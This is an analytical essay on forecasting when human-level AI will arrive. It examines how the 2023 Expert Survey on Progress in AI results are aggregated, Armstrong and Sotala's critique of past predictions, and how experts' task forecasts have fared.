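Expert B's 50% year is also the middle of the three, so taking the median of the years gives the same result as taking the median of the probabilities. Adamczewski suspected that this was a theorem but had no proof. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) contains a proof that holds under certain conditions.

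Averaging the years was already misleading in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and it does not work at all here. The mean wait for a 50% chance was 1,310 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and about 784,000 years for full automation of labor (FAOL).

The median answers also allow a fairer comparison with Müller and Bostrom, who used the fixed-probabilities framing and found a median date 27 or 28 years ahead. With the same framing, the ESPAI median was 40 years ahead in 2016 and 20 in 2023. The typical ESPAI respondent in 2023 therefore expected a shorter wait than Müller and Bostrom's respondents did, even though the ESPAI definition of HLMI is much harder to meet. This is hard to see from the headline dates, which were 2040 for Müller and Bostrom and 2047 for the 2023 ESPAI.

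Neither the mean nor the median is clearly better. The median resists extreme answers, but it ignores how extreme they are. If expert A's forecast for year 20 fell from 95% to 25%, the mean would drop from 39% to 15%, and the median would stay at 20%. The median can also be unstable when opinion is polarised. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. When two such clusters are about the same size, a few people changing sides can move the median a long way.

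A third option, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to the difference between a chance of 1% and one of 0.1%. But a single answer of exactly 0% or 100% outweighs all the others, and many respondents gave such answers.

The choice of curve has little effect on the combined forecast. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through all three of a person's points, and some of the fits are very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance by year 150, but the fitted curve reached 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that match all three points exactly, the forecast hardly changed.

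Any curve is less trustworthy beyond the period that the questions cover. The fixed-years question about FAOL stops at 50 years, for which the average answer was only 25%. Later estimates are extrapolated, and a gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, even for someone who doubts that FAOL is possible. This is why the former AI Impacts employee is comfortable reading a forecast of 2116 as "maybe never".

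### One date or two

Adamczewski went further and treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of the same question. He pooled the answers, giving each question equal weight, and used the median curve with the flexible fits. The table compares the result with the original method, as he recalculated it. (His 50% date for FAOL is six years earlier than the published one.)

| Forecast from the 2023 data | 20% | 50% | 80% |
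|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean curve | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean curve | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled forecast reaches 50% in 2073, 26 years after the HLMI forecast's date of 2047. Pooling must account for nearly all of that difference, since Adamczewski notes that his method and the original one give very similar 50% dates when the questions are kept separate. Averaging also affects the higher probabilities, with the pooled forecast reaching 80% seven years before the HLMI forecast, even though half of its weight comes from people who gave much later dates.

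Adamczewski's main argument for a single figure is that readers will remember only one date whatever the survey reports, and if it reports two, they can choose the one that suits them. Of the first 20 papers that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, he found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is tiny, but it seems unlikely that readers would have picked HLMI, the earlier date, so consistently if they had thought the two equally important. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, had conceded something similar, writing that the HLMI forecast "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers.

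The argument for keeping the questions apart is that nobody knows whether respondents understood them as the same question. If they took "task" to mean something narrow, then 2073 combines forecasts of two different things. The date also depends on weighting the questions equally. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so weighting every answer equally would give an earlier date. Reporting only the pooled figure also leaves out one of the survey's most important findings, that a change of wording can move the answer by 69 years.

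Adamczewski has a good reply to those who object to pooling answers across question wordings. Grace's team already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, although one date is twice as far away as the other, so the same objection would apply to the 2047 estimate. But those two framings differ only in which number the respondent fills in, while "tasks" and "occupations" may mean different things to people. Adamczewski agrees that the separate results should remain available. He has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and "very low" confidence that switching from the mean to the median is one.

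The HLMI date alone is better for tracking opinion over time because the FAOL date is so volatile. But anyone who quotes 2047 as the date by which researchers expect machines to outdo people at everything should also quote 2116. The choice of measure will matter again when the 2024 results come out. AI Impacts recommended Adamczewski's report in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and Adamczewski says it plans to use his code for future surveys. If it also adopts his pooled figure, the headline date could move from 2047 to the 2070s even if no researcher changes their mind.

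## Armstrong and Sotala's analysis and the record of past forecasts

The choice of question and average explains why surveys produce different dates. One way to judge whether any of those dates are credible is to check how earlier predictions about AI turned out. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) did this in *How We're Predicting AI* for predictions made since 1950 and concluded that experts had shown no skill at dating human-level AI. A spreadsheet error undermines part of that conclusion but does not affect their reasons for expecting poor forecasts.

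### How 257 predictions became 95 dates

Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Two MIRI researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities.

Armstrong converted each of the 95 forecasts into a single year. If a forecaster gave a year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that year. He used the midpoint of a range and the median answer from a group of experts. Some forecasters had predicted only when a partial AI or a superintelligent one would arrive. He left those dates unadjusted because there were about as many of one kind as of the other.

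Dating vague statements required guesswork. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the example of "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years", which this method could place 50 years apart although the speakers probably mean much the same. AI Impacts later cleaned the dataset by removing duplicates, survey results and predictions about other things, and adding some missing predictions, which left 65 entries. The median of Armstrong's dates was 2030 both before and after the cleaning. AI Impacts' own reading of the statements gave a median of 2037, so the choice of method changed the median by only seven years.

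### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found weak evidence for the old joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. In the original dataset, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put it 16 to 25 years away. Their description of the evidence as weak seems right, since nearly two thirds of the predictions fell outside that range. A date within it makes a researcher's work sound important, and nobody can prove it wrong until late in the researcher's career.

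The predictions also varied widely. The follow-up paper *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives a standard deviation of 26 years, even without the dates after 2100. Whenever human-level AI arrives, a large share of these predictions will have been wrong by more than a decade.

Another popular theory, the Maes-Garreau law, holds that people predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. In AI Impacts' version of the data, age and predicted wait are almost uncorrelated (−0.017), whereas the theory implies that older people would predict much shorter waits.

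Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and they clustered in the same range as the rest. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why that does not follow. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if it was old, short-term or both. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2012, all the predictions from 1980 would have failed, along with the 10-year and 20-year ones from 1990 and the 10-year ones from 2000. Half of the failures would be 10-year predictions, compared with a third of all predictions. So if the failures look just like the whole dataset, the mix of short and long predictions must have changed over time.

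Comparing older and newer predictions directly is more useful. AI Impacts found that predictions made before 2000 and those made after it had much the same spread of years between the prediction and the predicted date. This is a mild reason to distrust the newer ones, because people using new information should have changed their answers.

### The mistaken comparison with non-experts

Armstrong and Sotala found that experts and non-experts gave almost identical answers, with 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) falling 16 to 25 years ahead. This was their most damaging finding, because there is little reason to survey AI researchers if a career in AI makes no difference to the forecast.

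However, Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the dataset never recorded who was an expert. The 62 "expert" predictions appear to be those labelled "expert authority", one of eight labels for how a person reached a prediction. An AI researcher who gave an argument instead of relying on intuition therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake, but the 2014 paper repeats the claim.

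Armstrong then recounted the predictions using AI Impacts' categories. AGI researchers are separate from other AI researchers here.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a great deal. Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the last, but it is weak among ordinary AI researchers, only 27% of whom chose that 15-year range. Each group is very small, and the data do not show which group is more accurate. But this dataset no longer supports the claim that AI researchers predict just like everyone else.

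### Why experts might do badly anyway

Armstrong and Sotala's other argument comes from research on expert judgment. According to the psychologist James Shanteau, experts do well when a task is repetitive and predictable, when they can break it into parts, and when they get feedback. Quick feedback matters most. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and can adjust. Someone who predicted in 1990 that human-level AI would arrive in 2030 still doesn't know, 36 years later, whether they were right, and will probably never make enough such predictions to learn from them.

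Armstrong and Sotala found that predicting when human-level AI will arrive has nearly all the features of a task that experts do badly. The one clear exception is that people expect some errors.

They also distinguish "grind", which needs only labor and money, from "insight", which needs new ideas. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, but it is much harder to predict when someone will have a new idea. For example, they saw no good way to predict when the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics, would be proved. A forecast based on the growth of computing power treats human-level AI as grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complain that forecasters often skip the step of showing that no new insights are needed.

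Credentials are not a reliable guide either. In 1955, four leading scientists proposed the Dartmouth summer workshop, expecting ten people to make a significant advance on problems such as language and abstraction in two months. Ten years later, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, correctly predicted that the optimism would fade. Armstrong and colleagues admit that, by any reasonable standard, the Dartmouth group should have been more reliable. They recommend asking experts to build a simple model and trusting its output over the experts' unaided judgment.

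### The people who volunteered

Grace's main objection to the dataset is that it consists of predictions by people who chose to make them in public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that people are more likely to state a belief if they think others do not share it, so surprisingly early dates are published more often. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, about half of the surveys gave later dates and the rest gave roughly the same dates. The overall difference seems to be about a decade or a little less.

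The bias matters most for the early years, where the evidence is thin. Armstrong's rule for groups counted Michie's whole 1972 poll, which had 63 respondents, as one entry. Grace found only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the dataset, excluding an apparent duplicate of the poll. After cleaning the data, AI Impacts kept only six of the early public statements. All six predicted a wait shorter than the dataset's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The first people to publish predictions were therefore probably unusually optimistic, but the responses to Michie's poll show that their colleagues did not necessarily share their optimism.

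This objection makes Armstrong and Sotala's data a poor guide to what a survey would have found. But survey respondents also lack feedback, so the objection does not show that they forecast any better.

### Whether survey dates keep their distance

The number of years ahead that respondents forecast has varied between surveys, which suggests they were not simply naming a comfortable distance. The polls from 1972 to 2013 ranged from 27 to more than 50 years ahead. The ESPAI surveys, which all asked the same question about HLMI, gave forecasts of 45 years ahead in 2016, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Had the distance stayed at 45 years, the 2023 forecast would have been 2068 instead of 2047. Between 2016 and 2022, the distance fell by seven years in six, so respondents behaved much more like people with a fixed year in mind.

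The 2023 forecast is the first in the series to fall within the range of 16 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala considered suspicious. Since no earlier forecast did, a long-standing habit of answering "20 years" cannot explain the 2023 result.

Forecasts for individual tasks show some sliding. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 answers for 32 tasks and found that the typical predicted date had moved three years later. That is half the shift expected if respondents had placed the tasks the same number of years away in both surveys. Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years to convey how hard a task sounds, and that the same number conveys the same difficulty whatever the year.

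However, as AI Impacts notes, some reasonable forecasts keep human-level AI the same number of years away as time passes. Suppose it has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have waited. It would then take about 23 years to reach a 50% chance that it has arrived, and after ten years without success, it would still take about 23 more.

### Forecasts that have come due

The tasks are the best test of ESPAI respondents' judgment so far, because some have already become feasible. Respondents estimated when each task would be feasible, which Grace and colleagues defined as one of the best-resourced labs being able to do it in less than a year if it chose to. The table gives the 50% dates for six tasks. The aggregates for 2016 and 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and the medians come from Alexander. "By 2033" means that the aggregate forecast gave at least even odds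 that the task would be feasible within ten years.

| Task | 2016 aggregate | 2016 median | 2022 median | 2023 aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 2020 | 2019 | 2027 | By 2033 |
| "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | By 2033 |
| Write a high-school history essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | By 2033 |
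| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" | 2050 | 2051 | 2027 | By 2033 |
| "Routinely and autonomously prove" theorems publishable in top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove" | 2059 | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 |
| Given a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "solve one without more input from humans" | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 |

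Alexander scored the first two waves in 2023. The 2016 respondents did well: six tasks had come earlier than their median date and six later, and only one, the video game Angry Birds, had missed the 90% date. Their median for the school essay, 2023, was exactly right. (The published aggregate was 2026, so even this success depends on the choice of average.)

The 2022 respondents did much worse. They expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027, although an AI had already beaten top professionals in 2019. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and, by Alexander's grading, could do five tasks that respondents had placed four to ten years away. AI had achieved nine of the tasks by 2023, each before its median date in the 2022 survey.

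That last comparison is weaker evidence against the forecasters than it seems, because the earliest median date for any task in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no forecast could have proved too early by 2023. The grading is also subjective, and Alexander counts two tasks as achieved when scoring the 2016 survey but not when scoring the 2022 one. However, the 2022 respondents did underestimate the pace of progress by a better test, which counts the tasks achieved before the date by which respondents gave them only a 10% chance. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, about three of the 32 tasks would have been achieved that early, but eight were.

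The forecasts underestimated progress in mathematics even more. In 2023, the aggregate forecast for solving a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was 27 years, or 2050. Less than three years later, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's own unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute bears on whether the AI worked "without more input from humans", but the 2050 forecast was far too late either way.

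The Putnam is a contest for undergraduates, with problems whose answers are already known. AI that can settle famous open questions has almost certainly reached that standard too, which makes the 2016 survey's date at least 23 years too late. The 2022 median of 2027 was close. The task about publishable theorems is harder to score, because AI would also have to choose the theorems and do so routinely, and solving a famous problem that people have already stated doesn't show that it can.

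Forecasts about a year ahead have a mixed record. LEAP's panel forecast a score of 14% for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 exceeded that score soon after the survey closed. AI Digest's forecasters were about right on benchmarks in their survey for 2025. Both groups get the quick feedback that Armstrong and Sotala considered essential, but success over one year may not carry over to forecasts twenty years ahead.

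### From single tasks to human-level AI

The 24-year error on the Millennium Prize task does not justify moving the HLMI date earlier by the same amount. Subtracting 24 years from 2047 gives 2023, the year of the survey, when machines could not do every task better and more cheaply than people.

The errors found so far are also a biased sample. In 2026, observers can tell if a forecast date of 2050 was too late, but not if it was too early. Forecasts that were too early can be identified only after their dates have passed, as happened with folding laundry. The 2016 forecast gave AI an even chance of doing this within 5.6 years, but by Alexander's count it still could not do it as well as a person in 2023.

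HLMI requires AI to be able to do every task, so its date depends on the tasks AI masters last. In 2023, respondents thought AI would need 17 years to be able to install the wiring in a new house, and progress in mathematics is little evidence of whether they were right. They also placed the Millennium Prize task three years after HLMI, which is inconsistent if HLMI includes that task. Different people answered the two questions, but the mismatch suggests that respondents did not estimate the HLMI date by working out which abilities would come last.

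Respondents may not have been able to predict the order in which AI would master tasks. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the actual order. This is a reason to widen the range around the HLMI date in both directions. The case for also moving the date earlier depends on why a respondent chose a late one. A researcher who thought mathematics would hold AI back for decades should now expect HLMI sooner, but one who thought electricians' work would do so has learned very little.
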